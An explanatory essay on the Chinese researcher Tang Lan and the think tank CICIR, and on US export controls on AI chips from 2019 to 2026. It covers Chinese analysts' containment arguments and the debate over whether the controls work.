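# Tang Lan on US-China technology competition, export controls and AI

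## Who Tang Lan is, and the US controls at issue

Tang Lan (唐岚) is a Chinese researcher on cybersecurity and US-China relations. Tang's documented posts are all at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large state think tank in Beijing that studies foreign countries, especially the United States. Since 2019 the US government has restricted China's access to a widening range of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and so to much of the processing power ("compute") that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. CICIR has argued publicly against these restrictions, and foreign analysts read its arguments for hints of what Chinese leaders think. How far the arguments can be attributed to Tang or to the leadership depends on Tang's job, what kind of institution CICIR is, and who signed each text.

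### Tang Lan's documented career

Tang was taking part in international exchanges on cyberspace by 2010. *Global Cyber Deterrence* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) sets out views from China, the United States, Russia, India and Norway on how to deter cyberattacks. The EastWest Institute, which ran unofficial talks among the major powers, published the essays that April without endorsing any of them, ahead of its first world cybersecurity summit in Dallas.

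By 2 October 2015 Tang was deputy director of CICIR's Institute of Information and Social Development. The commentary website China-US Focus listed that position beside an op-ed on Xi Jinping's pledge to keep China open to Western technology. Tang's op-ed of 4 January 2016, *Wuzhen Proposals will Boost Sino-US Cyber Cooperation*, lists the same position.

*U.S.-China Relations in Strategic Domains* (Tanner and Wang 2016), a longer work, followed in April 2016. In it, pairs of American and Chinese scholars wrote about the sea, nuclear weapons, cyberspace and outer space. Tang wrote the cyberspace chapter with Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. The National Bureau of Asian Research, in Seattle, ran the project with a Peking University institute, and the team met in Beijing and Honolulu.

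On 27 June 2016 Tang spoke in Beijing on a panel that the Carnegie Endowment's centre at Tsinghua University convened. The event page, Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Ensuring Strategic Stability and Prosperity in Cyberspace* (2016), again gives Tang's post as deputy director, with a slightly different translation of the institute's name. That is the latest dated title, and Tang's current post is unconfirmed. (Xue Lan and Tang Xinhua, two Tsinghua scholars whose names often turn up in the same searches, are different people.)

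CICIR also ran a regular cybersecurity dialogue with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Diplomats call this format "track 1.5", between official talks and unofficial "track two" ones, because both officials and scholars attend. The tenth round took place in Beijing in January 2017 (CFR, *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue*, 2017), and another followed that November (Segal, *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, 2017). Tang's attendance at either round is unconfirmed.

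These dated texts and events all came before the first US measure described below. In those years Tang studied how states behave in cyberspace, which covered hacking, internet governance and the security of network equipment. Chips came up as one part of a supply chain that each government feared the other might tamper with or cut.

### What kind of body CICIR is

The most detailed public account of CICIR is the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The center was the US intelligence community's unit for monitoring foreign media, and it based the profile only on published material. Aftergood (2011) pointed out in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* that outsiders could read such work only through unauthorised disclosures. CICIR then had 380 staff, about 150 of them research fellows or associate fellows, in eleven institutes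 and several smaller centres.

"MSS" is the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Open Source Center treated CICIR's affiliation with it as a fact that Chinese media rarely acknowledge. The best single piece of evidence is a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the official Xinhua news agency, which called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. Geng Huichang, CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993, also became Minister of State Security in 2007. Other evidence is weaker. Two sensationalist Hong Kong magazines agreed that CICIR did research for the ministry but disagreed about whether it was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau". The American political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in 2002 that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills, but that CICIR answered bureaucratically to the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the Communist Party's top foreign policy body.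 Much of this evidence is old, but CSIS still places the institute under the ministry in the notes to its translations of Chinese articles. The affiliation seems well attested, but this evidence doesn't show how much the ministry shapes what a given researcher publishes.

When the Open Source Center examined CICIR's website in 2011, the site's description of whom it advises mentioned only "relevant government departments" and government-commissioned projects. Shambaugh named the Leading Group as CICIR's principal customer. A columnist in The Korea Times (2020) wrote that CICIR has its own channel to China's top leadership, separate from the one in which other scholars compete for attention, but presented this as generally "known" rather than documented. Such institutions normally send reports to officials. War on the Rocks, an American outlet on security affairs, counts 25 Chinese institutions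 that specialise in international affairs and describes the think tanks among them as parts of the party-state that circulate reports to ministries and party offices and host track 1.5 dialogues. China also has "civil" think tanks, which, unlike CICIR, have no public parent body. According to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute for China studies, these have the least direct effect on policy and can struggle even to get data.

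A CICIR article is not a statement of policy, even though the institute is close to power. Specialists sort Chinese sources by how reliably they reflect the leadership's view. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) popularised one such ranking, by the former CIA analyst Alice Miller, which runs from authoritative through quasi-authoritative to non-authoritative media. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* similarly separates party documents from "non-authoritative books and articles", and CICIR's public output belongs in the second group. It can show which arguments circulate among people who brief officials and what the institute wants foreigners to hear, but not whether a leader accepted an argument. It may also differ from what CICIR writes for internal readers. One of the Hong Kong magazines named two restricted bulletins that CICIR reportedly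 produced for officials.

Even the institute's journals don't reliably show an institute position. The Open Source Center surveyed *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi*, CICIR's main Chinese-language journal, for June 2009 to December 2010 and found that CICIR's own researchers had written only 26 percent of the articles, while scholars at prominent universities and other think tanks had written 36 percent.

### Signed texts and institute texts

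A text signed by Tang Lan is evidence of what Tang was willing to argue in public, often to an American audience, while holding a post at a state institute. An institute text, which comes from CICIR or one of its research teams and does not name Tang, has more institutional authority but is not evidence of any one employee's views.

CICIR's division of labour in 2011 is a reason not to treat its papers on chip controls as Tang's work, even though Tang held a senior post in the part of CICIR that dealt with information technology. Tang's institute covered information security policy, the social effects of computerisation and online public opinion. A separate Center for Economic Security Studies had "scientific and technological security" in its remit, and the Institute of American Studies followed US policy. A CICIR paper on chip controls could have come from any of these, or from a team drawn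 from several.

The 2016 chapter presents the views of both Segal and Tang. Segal's post about it, *Reducing and Managing U.S.-China Conflict in Cyberspace*, describes its conclusions as shared ("we conclude"), and nothing in the chapter's byline assigns particular passages to Tang. The notes on the Carnegie panel attribute views only to "panelists" and "experts", so they are not evidence of what Tang in particular said.

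### The US controls, 2019 to January 2025

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes the rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. A control can depend on the item, the destination, the buyer or the purpose. The department's Entity List, which applies to buyers, names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department usually refuses these licences.

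In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. American firms could no longer ship Huawei parts, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. The department said Huawei had acted against US national security and foreign policy interests, and cited a criminal indictment accusing the company of evading sanctions on Iran.

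The listing left a large gap. Huawei designed its Kirin phone processors in China and had them made by TSMC, the contract chipmaker in Taiwan. These chips never passed through the United States and might contain no American parts, so a ban on American exports did not cover them. Commerce closed the gap in May and August 2020 by rewriting an old provision, the foreign direct product rule, for Huawei. The rule treats a foreign-made item as subject to US law if it was made using certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from it. TSMC's production lines depended on American machines from firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a Kirin chip was a "direct product" of American technology. Because the customer was Huawei, TSMC needed a US licence to deliver the chip from Taiwan to China. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. Breaking the rule would have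 risked its access to the American machines.

Earlier controls had targeted single companies, but the measures of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. One part restricted chip purchases by requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI processors, and computers containing them, to China. A wide range of goods bound for Chinese supercomputers also needed a licence. Commerce set two thresholds for chips, and the control covered only those that met both. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per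 second. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to chips made abroad, which was essential because TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips.

The other part of the package restricted China's ability to make its own chips. Supplying equipment to Chinese factories required a licence if they made advanced memory or logic chips of roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. US citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to support such production, even if no American goods were involved. The Commerce Department justified the package on military and human rights grounds, saying China could use advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance.

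Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had signaled the shift a few weeks earlier, when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in certain technologies and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could. The administration called its method "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. It said it did not want decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' technology supply chains, markets and research. The two policies differ in scope, but a government can extend its controls one item at a time without ever announcing a decoupling, so much of the later argument is about how far the controls expanded.

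The controls first grew because companies designed chips around the thresholds. Nvidia sold China the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link-speed test and relied on processing performance, adding a test of performance per unit of chip area so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Commerce said it aimed to stop circumvention. It also put more stress on AI itself than before, citing its uses in military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence.

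In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. It also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The US government said it wanted to impair China's capacity to produce the advanced chips used in future weapons and military AI. New foreign direct product rules extended the controls to equipment made in third countries, but exempted states such as Japan and the Netherlands that had comparable controls.

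The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest of the controls. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and limits that varied by destination. The United States and 18 close partners kept nearly free access, while China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries faced a national ceiling for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of processing performance, on the same measure as before. An Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, scores about 15,800, so the ceiling equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders and approved data-centre operators fell outside it. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the trained parameters of the most powerful AI models, but exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Washington argued that chips were reaching China through third countries, that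 hostile states could use advanced AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and that the most capable systems should be built in places with adequate security. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

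## What Tang Lan, CICIR and other Chinese analysts argue

Tang Lan's fullest signed text on technology rivalry with the United States is the 2016 chapter on cyberspace, written with Adam Segal, in Tanner and Wang's volume. It predates all of these measures and does not discuss export controls. But it contains an early version of the complaint Chinese writers have since made about chips, that the United States uses its technological lead to hold China back.

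### Segal and Tang on cyberspace, 2016

Segal and Tang describe each country's interests and how each sees the other, then what the two have in common. Readers can therefore tell which views belong to "the Chinese side", but not which of them Tang holds. Footnotes in the volume's chapter on nuclear weapons credit each side's perspective to one of that chapter's two authors, but the cyberspace chapter has no such footnotes.

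In the American account, an open internet benefits trade, free expression and intelligence gathering. US companies dominated the internet in much of the world, and Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the National Security Agency exploited this to collect foreign data. Washington wanted to keep spying for political and military purposes while establishing a rule against stealing trade secrets to help companies compete. Chinese officials and academics called this distinction a double standard. Even so, in September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such commercial theft.

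Americans also thought China feared being caught in a "technology trap", dependent on American, Japanese and European firms for core technologies. Segal and Tang cite a Chinese magazine's 2012 estimate that 90 percent of China's microchips, components, network equipment and communications standards relied on imported technology. Beijing was responding with research funding and rules favouring "secure and controllable" products. Americans believed it was also using industrial espionage, which Chinese leaders denied.

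In the pages on Chinese views, the same dependence is a danger that the United States had made worse. Washington kept Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms equipment maker, out of the American market on security grounds, while Cisco, Microsoft and IBM supplied much of the backbone of China's internet. When Beijing drafted its own security rules, which it regarded as modelled on international practice, Washington condemned them. The argument is that "the weaker state should be worried about the stronger one," not the reverse. China wanted an assurance that the United States would not use its technological advantage to hurt Chinese interests.

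Segal and Tang's chapter usually specifies who holds a view. "A few" Chinese analysts believe that the United States is stuck in Cold War thinking and wants to compete with China in every part of cyberspace. A majority of Chinese academics expect it to continue a strategy of containment and deterrence. Senior officials tend to be calmer than the scholars. But the chapter does not attribute one of its strongest claims to anyone in the text, that the ultimate aim of the United States is to stay ahead of China "by controlling technology, resources, and information". The footnote cites a 2013 article in a Chinese journal, *Research on Marxism*. This claim is the closest Tang's known signed work comes to the later containment argument, but it is unclear whether Tang was endorsing it or reporting it.

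Segal and Tang look for common ground on supply chains. They warn that some policies then under consideration in both countries could make products less secure, raise costs and favour local firms. These included requirements to manufacture locally, hand over source code or build in "backdoors" that let the state get around encryption. They add that Chinese companies moving into foreign markets would come to value the low costs and large scale of global supply chains. At the 2015 summit, the two governments had agreed that cybersecurity rules for commerce should not discriminate by nationality. Segal and Tang propose that a working group of officials and companies build on that commitment by identifying the best ways to secure equipment and supply chains. They assume that both governments would rather protect a shared supply chain than divide it, which looked much less likely after 2019.

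Segal and Tang trace much of the conflict to a lack of trust, which is hard to build in cyberspace because so much happens in secret. States do not admit to attacks and often leave them to criminals or "patriotic hackers". Xi and Obama had welcomed a rule against crippling each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the two sides might define such infrastructure differently, and neither can inspect the other's cyber operations to check compliance. A crisis could escalate quickly, because military planners in both countries seem to think the attacker has the advantage, which gives each side a reason to strike first.

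Most of the chapter's proposals are therefore meant to build habits of cooperation. The two countries should help each other investigate cybercrime, share intelligence on terrorist groups' hacking abilities and fund more joint research. A joint team of experts could investigate an attack on a third party to work out what kinds of evidence the two governments might share. Above all, neither side should cancel talks to show displeasure. An earlier official working group broke down in May 2014 after US prosecutors charged five alleged Chinese military hackers.

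Segal and Tang (2016) published a shorter version for an American security audience on 27 April 2016, titled *Can the United States and China De-Conflict in Cyberspace?* It gives more detail on the crisis scenario, in which attacks on communications during a clash in the South China Sea could leave leaders unable to control their forces or to signal that they wanted to back down. The article leaves out much of the Chinese grievance and does not mention Huawei, ZTE or the charge that Washington wants to control technology. It says only that the Chinese side sees American calls for internet freedom and cyber deterrence as aimed at China, and that Beijing wants to depend less on foreign technology.

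Tang's other known signed texts add little on this subject. In the 2015 op-ed for China-US Focus, Tang presents Xi's pledge as proof that China sincerely wanted dialogue. "Can Cyber Deterrence Work?", Tang's essay with Zhang Xin in the 2010 collection by Tang and colleagues, covers a different subject. A limited search in Chinese and English found no later article or interview by Tang on chips, AI, decoupling or alliances. One may well exist, but for now there is no basis for attributing a view on the chip controls to Tang.

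### CICIR on the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

In May 2025, a research team at CICIR's Institute of Technology and Cybersecurity argued in a commentary on CICIR's public WeChat account that American "containment" of Chinese AI had entered a "Trump 2.0 era" (CICIR 2025). The commentary names no individual authors.

The occasion was the Commerce Department's withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The earlier chip controls stayed in force, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Commerce promised a replacement but gave no date. It also issued three guidance documents. One warned companies that using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, probably violated US export controls. Another advised them on how to keep American chips from being diverted to forbidden buyers, and the last restated existing "catch-all" controls on certain uses and users.

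The CICIR team begins by arguing that Washington dropped the rule to protect American interests, not because it had softened towards China. In its account, the Trump administration and technology companies led by Nvidia accepted that the rule could help keep AI technology from reaching China, but objected that it would burden US companies, damage AI cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. The team cites months of reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg and others to show how opinion in Washington moved from amending the rule to scrapping it.

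The team then explains that the guidance came out on the same day to spare companies a confusing gap before the next rule and to give them an early indication of what that rule would contain. The guidance was officially about "overseas AI chips", but the team thinks its "China content" was high, and cites the warning about Huawei's Ascend as its first example. From this, the team forecasts that export controls on China under Trump will only tighten.

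The team sums up American strategy in a pun. A common Chinese idiom, *kaiyuan jieliu*, advises people to increase their income and cut their spending, or literally to open the source and restrict the flow. The team replaces the character for "restrict" with one of the same sound that means "intercept". Washington, it argues, opens the source by spreading American AI around the world, and intercepts the flow by keeping Chinese AI from spreading. The result would be a "de-Sinicized" global AI ecosystem, in which other countries build on American technology and China has little influence. (The English translation has "open source" for the first half of the pun, which is misleading, because the team is not talking about open-source software.)

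The team's claim about who the guidance was aimed at is well supported. Commerce named a Chinese company's chips, and Hürriyet Daily News' *How the US-China chip conflict is evolving under Trump* reports that it also warned of "potential consequences" if American chips were used to train Chinese AI models. The Ascend example needs correcting, though, because the CICIR team quotes wording that Commerce soon changed, according to The China Academy, a commentary website. Commerce first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It then revised the announcement to alert companies to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The revised warning is milder but covers more than Huawei.

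The guidance built on the foreign direct product rule. The US Commerce Department presumed that Huawei had relied on American technology to design or make the chips without the necessary licence, so any company that used them, in any country, could be breaking US law. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 21 May that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating Chinese law against foreign sanctions. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, pointed out that companies outside China could therefore break American law by using the chips and then Chinese law by cooperating with American investigators.

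Bishop, an American who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, also saw the repeal partly as a response to Chinese competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong open-weight model that China could offer to the world for free. Bishop thought Washington wanted to respond with better chips and better free models while China could not make enough AI chips even for its own market. His view supports the first half of CICIR's pun, but selling more American technology is ordinary competition and does not by itself exclude China. The case for a "de-Sinicized" ecosystem depends on the second half, for which the Ascend guidance is the team's best evidence.

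The team's description of the strategy as "very clear" is harder to accept. By its own account, the rule was dropped because companies and officials objected to what they would lose under it, and a lobbying fight can produce a coherent policy that nobody planned. Huang Jing and Guo Haoning, writing in China Daily in August 2025, describe an administration trying to balance technological leadership against commercial interests, and moving from a narrow blockade towards a plan to dominate world markets. Later policy looks more deliberate. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete AI packages for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a "dual-track" policy that combines such exports with tighter review of access to advanced chips, which is close to what the CICIR team had described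 ten months earlier.

### Other Chinese analysts on containment and coalitions

Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already studied the role of allies. Zhao (2023), in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US chip containment of China from a geotechnology perspective"), uses international relations theory's distinction between internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength against a rival, and external balancing, in which it works with other states. Zhao classifies American industrial policy, export controls and investment screening as internal balancing, and a "chip alliance" led by Washington as external balancing.

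Zhao describes this alliance, which is not a single treaty organisation, as layered and modular, with governments, companies and research institutes cooperating on protecting intellectual property, on research and on rearranging the chip industry. According to Zhao, it is under strain because American chip companies have conflicting interests and clash with their own government, and because Washington disagrees with its allies.

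Two of these strains reappear in CICIR's account of the Diffusion Rule, in which Nvidia opposed the rule and officials worried about relations with allies. Zhao treats such conflicts as constraints on containment. The CICIR team argues that they led Washington to change its methods while the pressure on China kept growing. The repeal alone is not enough to show which view is right, because a government can drop one rule under pressure from business and still tighten another.

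In *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0", 2025), Zhu Feng and Ling Banghao of Nanjing University are more optimistic from Beijing's point of view. They agree that technology is the centre of American competition with China and that the policy will not change soon, but they think the United States cannot keep it up for long. In their view, allies lack the motivation to join a coalition against China because they want strategic autonomy and have their own economic interests. They also see growing differences over China within the United States and a shrinking gap in national power between the two countries. CICIR's forecast covers only Trump's second term, so the two forecasts could both be right if controls tighten for some years before the United States can no longer sustain the policy.

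Cai Cuihong, another Fudan professor, sees the shrinking gap as the reason for American pressure, whereas Zhu and Ling think it makes that pressure harder to sustain. Cai and Wang (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("The US strategy of 'turning into war' its technology competition with China"), argue that China's rapid catching-up has made Americans panic about losing their dominance. If Cai and Wang are right, each Chinese technical success could bring new restrictions, at least for a while.

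Cai and Wang use "turning into war" to mean that Washington applies the logic of military strategy to technology. Its defensive measures strengthen American innovation, for instance through the Biden administration's tax credits for clean energy and electric vehicles. Its offensive measures draw on four traditional strategies of war, which they call attrition, denial, punishment and risk. In military theory, attrition wears an opponent down, denial stops the opponent from reaching a goal, punishment makes resistance painful, and a risk strategy threatens worse to come. The methods include export controls, investment screening, closed markets, limits on scientific exchange and technology alliances. Cai and Wang think these are meant to monopolise key technologies and set technical standards. They see the same core strategy under presidents of both parties.

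Cai has since put more weight on what is new under Trump. In *From Technology to Power* (2026), Cai and a different co-author, Wang Yibo, argue that Trump's second term has turned AI from a technological tool into a component of American power and an expression of Trump's personal authority. This is hard to square with CICIR's account of one clear national strategy, since a policy that depends on a president's authority can change when the president changes his mind. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha interview from August, Cai comes closer to CICIR, saying that the United States has moved from denying China technology to contesting the global AI ecosystem.

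All these writers see the controls as an attempt to preserve American superiority, whereas the US government justifies them by the military uses of advanced computing. Both explanations can be true. When Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, he was making a security argument and also saying openly that Washington meant to stay ahead. The real dispute is whether the lead is meant to protect the United States from specific military dangers or is an end in itself. If it is meant as protection, Washington should be willing to leave harmless trade alone, so the scope of the controls is better evidence of their purpose than either side's statements.

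Cai and Wang advise Beijing to respond actively to American pressure while keeping relations stable and working for a healthier global technology order. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("A new stage of the US-China AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period"), want the two countries to cooperate in selected areas, including AI safety, even as they compete.

Specialists in innovation policy have given Beijing more practical advice. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) describes a project to study "chokepoints", the technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. China's National Natural Science Foundation launched it in April 2019, weeks before the Huawei listing. The six lead scholars had a year and modest grants, the largest about $35,000. Chen Jin of Tsinghua University, who led the main study, and a co-author argued that coordination between ministries was too weak and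 that China needed a higher-level body to direct science and technology. Zhang Zhihe, who studied the chip industry, recommended training more specialists, spending more on basic research and having universities and companies work together on specific problems.

Zhang and several colleagues also studied Japan's trade and technology conflict with the United States in the late twentieth century. They argued that Japan, an American ally, gave in to pressure and then stagnated for a long time, while China, which is not an ally, could resist by relying on itself. According to a university summary of Zhang's project, a confidential report from it went to Liu He, the vice premier then in charge of the economy. In 2023 Beijing created a Central Commission for Science and Technology much like the body Chen had called for. Laha doubts that the scholars were the source of such policies, and thinks it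 more likely that officials were already considering the ideas and the research added support for them.

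## Whether export controls and technology coalitions work

American supporters of the controls would accept part of CICIR's description of US aims, since they openly want the United States to keep its lead in AI. Americans disagree about whether the controls help preserve that lead and what drawbacks they have.

### The American arguments

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that compute was likely to decide the contest. He granted that China has world-class engineers, plentiful energy and sophisticated AI companies. But companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, and China has fewer and worse chips than the United States and its allies. Withholding finished chips limits what Chinese companies can do now, but Feith thinks it may matter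 even more to withhold chipmaking machines, which limits what they can do later.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, focuses more on the military. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that China wants advanced AI for military command, autonomous weapons and target recognition, and that controls delay these uses even when some chips get through.

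Supporters also deny that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. FDD points out that Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later, while the American chip controls took shape only after 2019. Segal and Tang's 2016 chapter supports this chronology, since it already described Chinese rules favouring "secure and controllable" products. Feith adds that China became dominant or self-sufficient in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. These are good reasons to think that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have changed its pace.

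The critics' main claim is that export controls have sped up China's development of its own chips. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell accept the security case for denying China the most advanced chips. But they argue that Beijing used to spend mainly on manufacturing, because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and that the controls pushed it to spend heavily on its own chip research as well. Their main example is Huawei, which seemed headed for irreversible decline in 2019 but by 2024 was selling products with advanced chips again. One of its phone ranges used 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones.

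They also point to the harm to American and allied companies, which lost revenue that would have paid for research and now find it harder to follow what Chinese competitors are doing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a similar commercial argument. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang called conceding the Chinese market a disservice to the United States.

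Feith thinks chip sales in China are the wrong measure of success, because the same chips would help Chinese companies train better models, build better cloud services and sell both to other countries. FDD argues that sales would not bring lasting influence either, since Beijing would use American chips only until it could replace them. The Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell to China again tested some of these claims.

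### CICIR's forecast and the later chip decisions

In May 2025 the CICIR team forecast that controls on China would only tighten under Trump, and the latest evidence at the time supported this. In April the administration had blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to fit within US limits. Its fast memory makes it useful for running AI models on a large scale. But three months after the block, the administration told Nvidia it could resume shipments, as Becher (2025) reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

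A larger concession followed in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which Feith describes as far beyond anything China can produce at scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had previously applied a presumption of refusal to such exports. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review of applications for the H200 and equivalent chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

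From December 2025 through May 2026, BIS then cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Applicants had asked for 3.4 million, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Министерство торговли США разрешило продать Китаю 879 тыс. ИИ-чипов Nvidia и AMD* (2026), so BIS approved about a quarter. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

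Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Feith had suggested in June that Chinese resistance might explain the delay as much as American strictness, because some officials in Beijing may want Chinese labs to depend on Huawei. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing was letting the chips in through its own licences and requiring buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. These restrictions fit Feith's explanation and support FDD's view that Beijing will not let its companies become dependent on American chips again.

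Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia still had US approval, so its decision does not count as Washington tightening export controls.

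US policy on the Entity List was also uneven. In September 2025 BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" that automatically applied the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The administration suspended the rule that November, after Beijing threatened retaliation. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs*, published in the state-run Global Times, that China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures at the same time. Feith also testified that 2026 was on course to have the fewest additions to the list in a decade.

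Even the repeal that prompted CICIR's forecast seems to have loosened the controls. The Biden administration had made existing restrictions on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Feith explained that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule without replacing it, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips. BIS did not state that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026.

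The clearest tightening came in November 2026, when a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Renting these chips had given the companies computing power without any chip entering China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, on the same measure as the Diffusion Rule's national ceilings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

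CICIR's forecast was therefore wrong about the H20, the Affiliates Rule and the H200. It was more accurate about access to American chips outside China, where the November rule goes beyond what BIS was enforcing in May 2025. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term expansion of the controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". A more cautious forecast of this uneven expansion would have been correct.

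The team's mistake was probably to treat the administration as having a single strategy. While Kessler was reportedly hurrying H200 approvals, other parts of the government wanted tighter rules. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. This record fits CICIR's view less well than Zhao Minghao's view that commercial interests constrain containment. It also shows that Washington will suspend a control as part of a trade bargain with Beijing, which neither account emphasised.

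### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The evidence that controls have held China back is strongest for hardware. Feith cites an estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as much. These estimates come from Americans who mostly favour controls, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that their companies are short of advanced chips.

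China also supplements its own production with smuggled chips, however. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Super Micro's buyers reportedly included two Chinese universities with close ties to the military.

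Smuggling on that scale weakens the supporters' argument, made by FDD, that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches that make large training clusters hard to build. If Feith's median is about right, smuggling has been one of China's main sources of compute. According to CSIS, Huawei also got around the controls, reportedly by using shell companies to have TSMC make two million chip components for its Ascend processors, enough for about a million of the two-component Ascend 910C. Some apparently successful Chinese substitution therefore relied on Taiwanese manufacturing.

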